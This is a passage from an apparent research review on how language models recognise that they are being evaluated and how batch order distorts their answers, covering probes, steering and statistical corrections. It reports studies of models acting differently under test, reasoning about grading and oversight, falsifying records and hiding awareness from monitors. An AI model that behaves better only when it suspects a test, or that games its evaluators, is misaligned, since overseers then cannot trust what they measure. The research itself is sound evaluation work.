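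The best evidence for recognition comes from the test that gave GPT-4 a single statement and the name of the survey. The model had no other statements to compare the statement with and no earlier answers to match, but its scores still shifted about as much as they did with five statements. Larger batches could have additional effects, but a shift of this size doesn't require them.

Even so, a model can recognise a personality survey without trying to look good. When GPT-4 answered questions in isolation, most of its scores were close to neutral, perhaps because it had little reason to give stronger answers. The name of the survey might have prompted it to answer as a definite character, and its training had favoured a friendly and conscientious one. Song and colleagues found some support for this kind of effect in four models, which they compared before and after instruction tuning. On a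 standard questionnaire about values, the value that an item measured explained 42% of the variation in ratings before tuning and 61% afterwards. When they reworded the items to make the values less obvious, the figure was about 45% both before and after tuning. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only four pairs of models.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

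Salecha and colleagues compared isolated statements with batches in a single prompt. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, can also present one item per turn in the same conversation. This would let a researcher see how the shift develops and change what stays in the model's context between items. For each of three explanations, the table shows how answers under different controls should compare with an isolated answer.

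| Control | Recognising the survey | Consistency among answers | Using more of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the survey and show one statement | Shift | No shift | No shift |
| Look only at the first answer in a batch of 20 | Shift | No shift | Shift |
| Ask one statement per turn and hide earlier answers | Shift | No shift | Shift |
| Put one personality statement among 19 unrelated items with the same rating scale | Little shift | Little shift | Shift |

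The second control may not require new experiments. When a model given a batch of 20 writes its first number, it has read every statement but has no earlier answers to be consistent with. Salecha and colleagues shuffled the statements in some runs and published their transcripts, so anyone could compare the first answers with the later ones.

In a conversation, the researcher can easily hide earlier answers by replacing each one with a neutral acknowledgement. The researcher could also insert undesirable answers, much as Armstrong exchanged Yes for No. A model that tends to make a good impression might then compensate with better answers, whereas one that tends to be consistent would continue to give undesirable ones.

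O'Malley proposes using unrelated filler items to keep the prompt length constant. The fillers should use the same rating scale, or they would remove the comparison as well as the clues. However, a list of unrelated questions also looks like a test, even if not a personality test. If the shift persisted among the fillers, the model might have recognised a test of some kind, used more of the scale or reacted to the longer prompt. Rewording the personality statements to hide what they measure, as Song and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities.

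### Suspicion that grows during a conversation

Models sometimes comment on a test without being asked. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, created 17 characters that ran on the same model and differed only in their written descriptions. Each character received 15 prompts in a single conversation. The prompts included a factual question about the Great Wall of China, a request for advice about a friend's weak novel, and another about a coworker who took credit for the user's work.

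The characters often recognised that this was an evaluation. A sceptical character called it a "lightning round" of scenarios and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework". Later in the conversation, the character speculated that the purpose was to see whether its advice changed between scenarios. Brennan and Cheong report that this awareness grew over the session, as one would expect if each prompt added to the evidence of a test.

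Brennan and Cheong ran each item only once per character, so this rise in suspicion could be due to chance. The content of the prompts could also explain it, because an ethical dilemma probably looks more like a test than a question about the Great Wall does. If the dilemmas came later, suspicion would have grown even without memory of the earlier prompts. They have since switched to a fresh session for each item, with several repetitions. That makes the characters easier to compare, but it prevents suspicion from building up. To study the build-up, they would need to repeat the whole conversation many times with the prompts in different orders.

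The sceptical character was the most vocal, but its description made it wary of exploitation, which may also have encouraged it to voice suspicion. Other characters may have recognised the test without mentioning it, or the sceptical one may have been playing its part without treating the conversation any differently.

The answers show little sign that suspicion changed their substance. All the characters answered the factual questions correctly. Brennan and Cheong compared the sceptical character with a warm, earnest one and found that both characters gave much the same core advice about the novel and the coworker. The sceptical character added precautions, such as collecting evidence before going to a manager, but these could be due to how the character was described rather than its suspicion.

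### Participants who guess the purpose

Brennan and Cheong compare this behaviour to demand characteristics, a term the psychologist Martin Orne popularized in 1962. Demand characteristics are cues that let participants work out an experiment's purpose, which may lead them to behave as they think the researcher wants. Responding to these cues differs from socially desirable responding. A participant who believes a study is about dishonesty might admit to more lies to be helpful, or to fewer to look good.

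*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, summarises later research on the subject. Corneille and Lush distinguish between knowing the hypothesis, wanting to comply with it and having a strategy for doing so. Participants who lack the motivation or the strategy may behave normally even if they have guessed the hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson tested more than 12,000 people and found that telling them the hypothesis did not change the effects of the experiments.

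GPT-4's scores did change when Salecha and colleagues named the survey. The two results are not directly comparable, because GPT-4 was told what kind of questionnaire it was completing, not what the researchers expected to find. A personality questionnaire also makes it unusually easy to give flattering answers, since it is obvious which ones make someone sound pleasant. In a harder task, a model might recognise the test and try to do well but be unable to improve its answer.

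Researchers often ask participants at the end of an experiment what they think it was about. They could ask a model the same question after the last item, so that the question doesn't affect its answers. But the question could prompt the model to consider the purpose for the first time. A probe of the model's internal activations would avoid this.

### Making a good impression harder

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tried to prevent socially desirable answers even when a model recognises the test. They replaced separate ratings with comparisons between two equally flattering statements about different traits. For example, a model might have to say whether it is more considerate or more hardworking, and neither choice makes a better impression.

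Okada and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the desirability of 98 personality statements from 1 to 9. They then formed 30 pairs of statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18 points. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered as 50 fictional people with known personalities, first with instructions to be honest and then with instructions to make the best possible impression. When the models rated the statements separately, the instructions to impress shifted their answers significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant.

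The pairs were less accurate at recovering the personalities that Okada and colleagues had assigned, although most correlations remained at 0.5 or higher. Part of this loss may come from having fewer answers, since 30 pairs produce half as many as 60 separate statements. The experiment also shows only that models can make a good impression when asked to, not that they do so unasked.

*GenPT* (2026) uses projective tests, in which the respondent interprets open-ended material instead of rating personality statements. It presented the tests as part of either a job interview or a confidential counselling session. Compared with questionnaires, the projective tests were most resistant to socially desirable answers when they assessed suicidal thoughts. However, small changes to the prompt caused more variation in answers to individual items than they did with questionnaires.

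Matched pairs could also help explain the original batch-size effect. A researcher could present Okada's pairs one at a time and then 20 at a time, without instructing the model to make a good impression. If a bias toward answers that look good caused the shift in GPT-4's scores, a similar model's answers should change little with the pairs. A change as large as the original would suggest another cause, such as a different use of the scale.

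## Recognising a test and reacting to its format

To test whether models could recognise a personality survey, Salecha and colleagues asked them where its statements came from. Researchers also look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning that many models write before answering, and in the models' internal activity. The first method measures what a model can work out when asked, the second what it writes unprompted, and the third what information its internal state contains. None of them measures whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which requires comparing its answers.

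### Asking models to classify transcripts

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models as judges on 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. The deployment transcripts include public chatbot conversations and coding sessions. The judges read each transcript and then answered a question, such as whether the interaction probably came from a benchmark or from a production system. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions that worked well for each judge. A transcript's score is the share of those questions to which the judge answered "evaluation".

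Each judge's result is an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment transcript, with ties counting as half. Suppose two evaluation transcripts score 1.0 and 0.6, and two deployment transcripts score 0.8 and 0.2. The evaluation transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The twelve judges ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested did best.

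An AUROC of 0.89 would not let a model be sure that it is being tested. A judge with roughly that score could flag 80% of evaluations but would also flag 20% of deployment transcripts. At those rates, if one conversation in a thousand were a test, only about 0.4% of the flagged conversations would be tests.

Asking about evaluations may itself make a model suspicious. Li and colleagues chose AUROC partly because a rise in suspicion that affects every transcript equally leaves their ranking unchanged. A question that raises suspicion mainly about ambiguous transcripts would still distort the result. The question's wording also affects the answer. On transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic professional and programming work, GPT-5.4 answered "evaluation" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive for the interaction, and more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. Both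 answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain practical tasks.

A more serious problem is that different models wrote the replies in the deployment transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, a figure that should have been zero because every transcript came from deployment. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like deployment. A judge can therefore seem better or worse at spotting tests depending on which model wrote the deployment transcripts, and this can change the ranking of the judges.

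Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had the judge write new ones, but the original model still explained 8.4–11.3% of the variation, with no clear decline as they replaced more. Earlier messages may have preserved the original style, or the judge may have imitated it. This is a problem for any test that replays real conversations with a new model.

Even with a perfect set of transcripts, the method would show only what a model can recognise when asked. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what the model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

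### What models write about tests

Researchers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, without raising the subject themselves. Usually a second model reads the reasoning and counts remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its training on capability tasks. The rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment evaluations, even though this part of the training included no alignment tasks, and stayed at zero in capability evaluations.

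A model may also recognise a test and mention it only when it matters. In one scenario, the prompt tells the model that it is in an evaluation and that a high score will block its deployment. The control prompt says that a low score will block it. Over training, remarks about the evaluation became much more common in the first version but not in the control. Both prompts announce the evaluation, so a difference in recognition cannot explain this result.

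Schoen and Nitishinskaya also count metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between late capability training and the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns.

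Models can behave differently in tests and deployment even when they don't mention being evaluated. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to add type hints (labels for the kinds of data in a program) more often in evaluations than in deployment. When they resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable remark about evaluation remained, its rate of type hints was still 7.0 percentage points higher in evaluations. The same procedure left a gap of 65.3 points in the other model. Because the researchers trained this behaviour into both models, the experiment doesn't show how common it is elsewhere.

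The count also depends on the grading model's instructions. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used GPT-5.4 to score answers to prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. On a scale from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (strategic adaptation), about 3–6% of answers from post-trained Olmo 3 models scored above zero. When GPT-5.4 rescored the same answers from 0 to 100, about 57–67% scored above zero, mostly near the top of the scale. At least one of these scales must be measuring something other than explicit remarks about a test.

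Developers publish rates of stated awareness in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, quote a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
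| Mentioned an evaluation spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Anyone who looked only at spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised fewer tests. Anthropic has since released other models, and these figures may not apply to them.

A model that often says it is being tested can also be hard to evaluate. Li and colleagues report from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that stated awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. Heidari and colleagues cite another Anthropic card in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of the model's alignment because the model's frequent mentions of being tested made the results unreliable.

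### Devbunova's test of a linear probe

A linear probe reduces a model's activations, the list of numbers that it computes at a token, to a single score. To build a simple probe, a researcher finds a direction v by subtraction, as Armstrong did for Yes and No, but uses pairs of prompts in which the user is either an evaluator or a real person. A new prompt with activations a then gets the score

a · v

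which is higher the further its activations lie in the evaluator direction. Another common method fits the weights in v to a large set of labelled prompts.

Heidari and colleagues built probes from 16 such pairs for six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated MASK prompts from real chatbot conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But a prompt's probe score hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test when answering. The rank correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than a random direction could produce.

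A probe doesn't depend on the model's honesty or on what the model writes. However, it can pick up any difference between the two sets of prompts, including those the model never uses. Benchmarks and conversations differ in many ways besides purpose, most obviously in format.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried to separate a prompt's purpose from its format, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four groups of prompts. The first group was benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the second was ordinary requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For the third, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as benchmark items. For the fourth, a casual evaluation, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

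The standard probe was trained on the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests, which Devbunova had matched in length. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The last two columns show the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Format | Intended label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
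| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT requests | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to detect benchmark format. It was not reacting to formal language, because it classified almost none of the ShareGPT requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic tone without changing their structure. A probe like this could give rising scores over a batch of numbered questions just because the prompt looks more and more like a benchmark.

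The experiment does not establish Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe learned the difference in context, though it may have. Devbunova trained the probe on 80% of the prompts and tested it on the other 20%, which came from the same four groups. The probe could therefore have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek's rewriting. Because the activations contain thousands of numbers, a linear probe can usually separate any two of four distinct groups from the other two, even if the split is arbitrary.

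One check would be to train a probe on a split that follows neither format nor context, with benchmark questions and ShareGPT requests on one side and MuTual lines and rewritten requests on the other. If this probe also reached nearly 100% accuracy, the paired probe's accuracy would be poor evidence that it had learned context. A better test would use evaluation and deployment prompts from sources the probe had never seen.

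Devbunova ran part of that test, with 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. The model may not represent these harmful requests as tests, but a probe that had learned to recognise the sources of its training prompts would probably give the same result.

The intended labels are questionable too. The opening line of a dialogue contains no test question, so it is unclear how a model could recognise that it comes from an evaluation. DeepSeek-V3 produced the rewritten requests for an experiment, and no user ever sent them, so a model that took one for a test item would not be obviously wrong.

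### Size, format and separate abilities

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models themselves to classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.644 on the transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts, no better than guessing. The model may represent the context but be unable to report it, or the paired probe may have been detecting the prompts' sources.

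Larger models might rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons. In the largest models tested, the share was about 60%, and most of the rest concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered.

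These are the reasons the models gave, and a larger model may just write better explanations. Singh and Chaudhary also measured how much each token contributed to the classification. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini but about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with larger models considering more of the prompt, although format can also be spread over many tokens. Several of the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models in Nayan's experiment still classified mainly by format.

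How fast evaluation awareness grows with model size depends on how researchers measure it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied linear probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that awareness grew with size as a power law. When Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to classify transcripts, a tenfold increase in size raised the AUROC by only about 0.07. Instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. The probe results might arise partly because larger models represent formats more distinctly.

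Nayan and colleagues then checked whether models that did well on one measure of evaluation awareness also did well on others. They compared six measures, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models better at classifying transcripts changed their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). They conclude that evaluation awareness is not a single capability.

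The absence of correlations is weaker evidence than it may seem. With about 34 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.34 to be significant, and many of the models classified transcripts little better than chance, so there were few real differences between models to correlate. A result within one model is more convincing. When Nayan and colleagues reworded questions about whether developers were overseeing the model, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the reworded questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the information remained in the model's activations.

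### Exam questions and the intent to evaluate

If a student pastes a multiple-choice question into a chatbot for help with an exam, the model may correctly recognise an exam question, but it would be wrong to infer that someone is evaluating the model. A harmful request that looks nothing like an exam may still make the model suspect that someone is testing its limits.

Donnelly and colleagues found these two kinds of recognition in different places. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. The table compares how often the original model mentioned each kind of test with how often the trained model used the sign.

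| Prompts | Original model mentions a test question | Original model mentions an intent to evaluate | Trained model uses the sign | Uses the sign when told it is under evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 34.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% | 14.8% | 62.1% |

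Across individual prompts, use of the sign had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test questions and −0.09 with its remarks about an intent to evaluate. The sign depends on more than format, because telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the sign's use to below 1% everywhere. Without such a statement, the model relied mostly on exam-like cues.

The training may have encouraged this, because for its second stage Donnelly and colleagues kept only the evaluation prompts on which the model already used the sign. If these were mostly exam questions, the training would have strengthened the link between the sign and exam questions. The sign is therefore a useful label for this model, but it may not reliably show what other models recognise.

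Donnelly and colleagues used the sign to evaluate methods of detecting when a model recognises a test but does not say so. They tried ten linear probes and two newer techniques that translate activations into words, applying all of them before the sign appeared. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 over four collections of prompts, and none beat chance on all four. If these results are typical, low rates of stated awareness are hard to check, because a probe could not reliably distinguish a model that fails to recognise tests from one that recognises them without mentioning it.

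A model's belief about the purpose of a test may also affect its answers. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each. They chose these requests because the model often mentioned a test when answering them. It refused 34.7% of the time when it mentioned no test, 42.6% when it wrote that the user was testing its capabilities, and 79.8% when it wrote that the user was testing its safety. Some requests probably look more dangerous than others and so prompt both refusals and thoughts of a safety test. However, when Zhuang and Aranguri gave each request equal weight, the refusal rate was still 32 percentage points higher when the model mentioned a safety test than when it mentioned a capability test.

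### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To see whether the remarks themselves affect compliance, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that did not mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about a test, and let the model continue. Compared with the neutral remark "The user is testing me", 10 of 11 more specific remarks changed the rate of compliance in the predicted direction. In the main comparison, compliance differed by 21.9 points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about refusing. The paper's results and discussion contradict each other about which kind of remark raised compliance, so the experiment supports only the conclusion that the content of the remark matters.

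Removing remarks about a test was harder. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut the reasoning off just before one, the model wrote another in 66% of its continuations. The model's suspicion seems to come largely from the prompt and the earlier reasoning, which remain after the remark is deleted.

Changing the prompt is simpler but affects more than whether a model recognises a test. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. If models behaved more safely because they believed they were being tested, telling them the situation was real should not have had the same effect. Both statements may just make the request seem more serious.

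Researchers can also steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Abdelnabi and Salem introduced this approach in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* to study how test awareness affects compliance with harmful requests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content reduced the model's remarks about evaluation and increased misaligned behaviour, which suggests the model behaved better when a scenario seemed fake. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where steering towards "evaluation" made harmful requests more likely to succeed and steering towards "deployment" made them less likely.

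Another problem with steering is that the direction for evaluation may overlap with the direction that makes a model refuse. If so, steering would change refusals even if recognition had no effect on them. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues measured this overlap in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). They identified neurons (single values within a layer) whose activity differed between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. They then held those neurons at their average level from the other sentences. Holding 5,000 neurons this way nearly eliminated remarks about tests, and holding more also reduced refusals substantially.

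Holding 30,000 neurons fixed reduced refusals from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention, so the loss of such remarks was not the main reason refusals fell. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons reduced refusals only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention without letting it act directly on refusal. They removed the part along the refusal direction from its change to each layer's output, much as Armstrong had removed the shared direction for Yes and No. Remarks about tests stayed rare, but many of the refusals came back. The difference between the two interventions shows that 48–57% of the original drop in refusals came from the direct effect on refusal.

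Missing remarks accounted for at most 4–10% of the drop, and the uncertainty around that estimate includes zero. Unstated recognition could explain at most the remaining 39–47%. Its true share may be well below that, because the neurons could affect refusal in other ways, including through refusal directions that Feng and colleagues did not preserve. An evaluator who attributed the whole drop to the model no longer recognising a test would overstate the effect of recognition at least twofold in this model.

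Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much recognising a test affects a model's answers. Bharadwaj summarises work by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models mention evaluations more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Heidari and colleagues report that the effect was causal in one model, Kimi K2.5, on harmful requests. They also cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which inserting remarks about evaluation into the reasoning of open-weight models had little effect on their answers. The models and tasks differed, so both results could be right.

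Any effect could also go in either direction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 reasoned more about grading and oversight over the course of capability training, while its rate of misaligned actions in the scenarios they examined fluctuated and ended up about where it had started. The model sometimes reasoned that a hidden check might catch a lie, and sometimes that nobody could check. A model that recognises a test can still be wrong about what the test rewards.

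## How to measure sequential dependence in a batch

The simplest measure of sequential dependence needs only a list of yes-or-no answers in the order the model gave them. It is the share of "yes" among answers that follow a "yes", minus the share among answers that follow a "no":

G = P(yes after yes) − P(yes after no)

If a model copies its previous answer with probability r and otherwise treats every question alike, G equals r. An evaluator can compute G from an old transcript without rerunning the model. But G can also be large when the answers don't affect one another.

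Suppose a model judges whether comments are acceptable, and the batch has two blocks of equal length. The first block contains mostly polite comments, and the model says yes to each with a probability of 80%. The second contains mostly rude ones, and the probability is 20%. Each answer is independent of the others. Two yeses in a row make up 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of neighbouring pairs in the first block and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% in the second, or 34% overall. Half of all pairs begin with a yes, so the share of yes after yes is 0.34 / 0.5 = 68%. A no followed by a yes makes up 16% of pairs in both blocks, so the share of yes after no is 0.16 / 0.5 = 32%. The two shares differ by 36 points even though no answer depends on another.

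The gap arises because a yes is a clue to the block. Four out of five yeses come from the polite block, and the next answer usually comes from the same block. If p is the yes-rate in a block and p̄ is the average over blocks of equal length, the artefact is

G = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

This is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36 for rates of 80% and 20%, but only 0.04 for rates of 60% and 40%, so moderate differences between blocks have little effect.

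A second model might copy its previous answer 36% of the time and otherwise have a 50% chance of saying yes to any comment. It would also say yes after 68% of its yeses and 32% of its noes, so G alone isn't enough to tell the two models apart.

### Shuffling within blocks

Psychologists call the artefact a pseudo-sequential effect, and it appears in real data. In *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences of perceptual choices* (2020), Zhang and Alais had 29 students judge which way a faint striped patch was tilted, 1,920 times each. The students took a break every 64 trials, which divided each student's data into 30 blocks. Some students leaned towards "clockwise" in one block and "anticlockwise" in another.

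To measure the artefact, Zhang and Alais shuffled the trials within each block 1,000 times and recomputed the dependence each time. Shuffling removes any effect of one trial on the next but doesn't change how many times each answer appears in the block. The shuffled data still showed a clear attraction to earlier answers, and the size of this attraction correlated at 0.98 with how much a student's leaning varied between blocks. Dependence on the earlier patches showed no such artefact. Zhang and Alais subtracted the average dependence in the shuffled data from the original figure and treated the remainder as genuine.

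In the comment example, shuffling within the two blocks leaves the gap at 36 points, so subtracting the shuffled gap from the original leaves nothing. For the model that copies itself, shuffling brings the gap close to zero, so nearly all 36 points remain. The test works only if the evaluator shuffles each block separately, because shuffling the whole batch would bring the gap close to zero for both models and make the artefact look like sequential dependence.

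Shuffling works less well when a standard drifts gradually, without clear blocks. *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion* (Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues, 2025) simulated people whose threshold for choosing one answer drifted slowly over 5,000 trials. The previous answer had no effect in the simulation, but a standard analysis found a tendency to repeat it, and larger drifts made this apparent tendency stronger. A language model that becomes more lenient further down a prompt would produce the same false result. Shuffling within shorter blocks removes more of the drift, but it also removes some real dependence if an answer affects several later ones.

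Some researchers have tried to correct for drift by using the next answer. The next answer cannot have caused the current one, so any association between the two should come from drift, and the researchers subtract it from the association between the current answer and the previous one. Vloeberghs and colleagues report that this correction fails for several kinds of real dependence. With plain yes-or-no answers, both associations come from the same neighbouring pairs, so the share of yeses that follow a yes is almost the same as the share that precede one. The subtraction would give about zero even for a model that constantly copied its previous answer.

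Testing the next item instead of the next answer avoids this problem if the items come in random order. Taubert and her colleagues used this test with profile pictures. It works for a language model only if the model receives one item per turn, because in a single prompt the model can read the next item before it answers the current one.

### The opposite error in short batches

Short sequences produce a bias in the other direction. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, give the example of flipping a fair coin three times and recording the share of heads among the flips that immediately follow a head. Six of the eight possible sequences have at least one such flip, and their shares are 0, 0, 1, 0, ½ and 1. The average is 5/12, although the true probability of heads after a head is ½.

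The bias is smaller in a batch of 25 but still noticeable. Suppose 13 of the answers are yes. For any yes, 12 of the other 24 answers are yes, while for any no, 13 are. So even in a random order, yes is about 1/24, or 4 percentage points, less likely after a yes than after a no. The same arithmetic produced the 3.4 points in Li and Ding's batches of 30 research proposals.

In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky did not correct for this bias and found no evidence that basketball players shoot in streaks. Researchers came to treat belief in the "hot hand" as a classic illusion. Miller and Sanjurjo later corrected the original analysis and found significant streaks in the same data. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) addresses the more general problem of testing many short sequences at once, which also arises in a batched evaluation.

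Pooling the pairs from all batches, instead of averaging one figure per batch, removes the bias if the answers are independent random draws. Pooling doesn't remove the bias if every batch contains the same items and the model accepts the same ones each time. Comparing the real batches with shuffled copies works in both cases, because the copies have the same number of yeses and therefore the same bias.

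### A baseline for each item

Shuffling within a block treats all its items as interchangeable. A regression can instead give each item its own baseline:

ln(P(yes) / P(no)) = α_i + γy

Here α_i is the baseline of item i, y is 1 if the previous answer was yes and 0 if it was no, and γ measures the dependence. If γ is 0.5, a previous yes raises the chance of another yes from 50% to 62%. In the comment example, the baselines would account for the difference between polite and rude comments, so γ would be close to zero.

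The regression works only if each item appears several times with different predecessors. If an item appears once, after a yes, its answer could reflect either its baseline or the previous answer. The regression should also have a baseline for each item rather than each batch. Miller and Sanjurjo note that a separate baseline for every short sequence makes a closely related bias worse.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used a similar method to test question order. Nine language models answered ten questions about each of 70 social-media comments. The questions ranged from whether the comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide, and all ten were in one prompt. The statistical model had separate terms for the comment, the question and the "severity" of the rater, meaning its reluctance to choose a more hateful category.

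Reversing the order of the questions increased the severity of most models. The change was significant for Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, MiniMax M2.5 and Grok 4.1, the four weakest models on a general index of capability. GPT-OSS 120B changed the most. Its odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories fell by a factor of 1.84, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%. Severity under one-question prompts was largely consistent with the original results.

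These figures describe a model's average shift, so increases on some questions could cancel decreases on others. The reversal also changed each question's position and the questions before it at the same time. A regression on the previous answer would come closer to measuring carry-over, but the previous answer depends on the previous item, so a researcher can add that item's baseline as another term. But if a judge accepts nearly every strong proposal and rejects nearly every weak one, no regression can separate the effect of accepting the previous proposal from the effect of that proposal being strong.

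### Changing the history on purpose

Researchers who study people often have to rely on statistical corrections for sequential dependence. A language model can answer the same item again with no memory of the last time, so an evaluator can change what came before the item and see whether the answer changes.

Comparing each item's answer in isolation with its answer in a batch removes the block artefact, because each item is its own control. The difference is the total effect of the batch, including position, neighbouring items, earlier answers and anything the batch reveals about its purpose. The comparison can miss dependence completely if the evaluator looks only at averages. For example, the model that copies itself 36% of the time says yes to half of the comments both alone and in a batch, so its average is the same in both conditions.

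Randomizing the order of the items gives more detail. If an item then gets more yes answers after one predecessor than after another, the predecessor caused the difference. However, each predecessor consists of an item and the model's answer to it, and random order does not separate the effect of the item from the effect of the answer.

Forcing the earlier answer, as *Written Once, Read Differently* does to measure coupling, isolates the effect of the answer itself. Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt can also do this, because chance then determines the earlier answer. But the model must give both answers reasonably often, and it must not write out its reasoning before answering, since the reasoning would differ along with the answer.

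The table applies these measures to the two models that G could not distinguish. It assumes long batches, where the small-sample bias is negligible.

| Measure (percentage points) | Two blocks, independent answers | One block, copies 36% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yes after yes minus yes after no | 36 | 36 |
| The same, minus the average of shuffles within blocks | 0 | 36 |
| The same, with a baseline for each item | 0 | 36 |
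| Average yes-rate in the batch minus in isolation | 0 | 0 |
| Yes after a forced yes minus yes after a forced no | 0 | 36 |

### Kang's question-order audit

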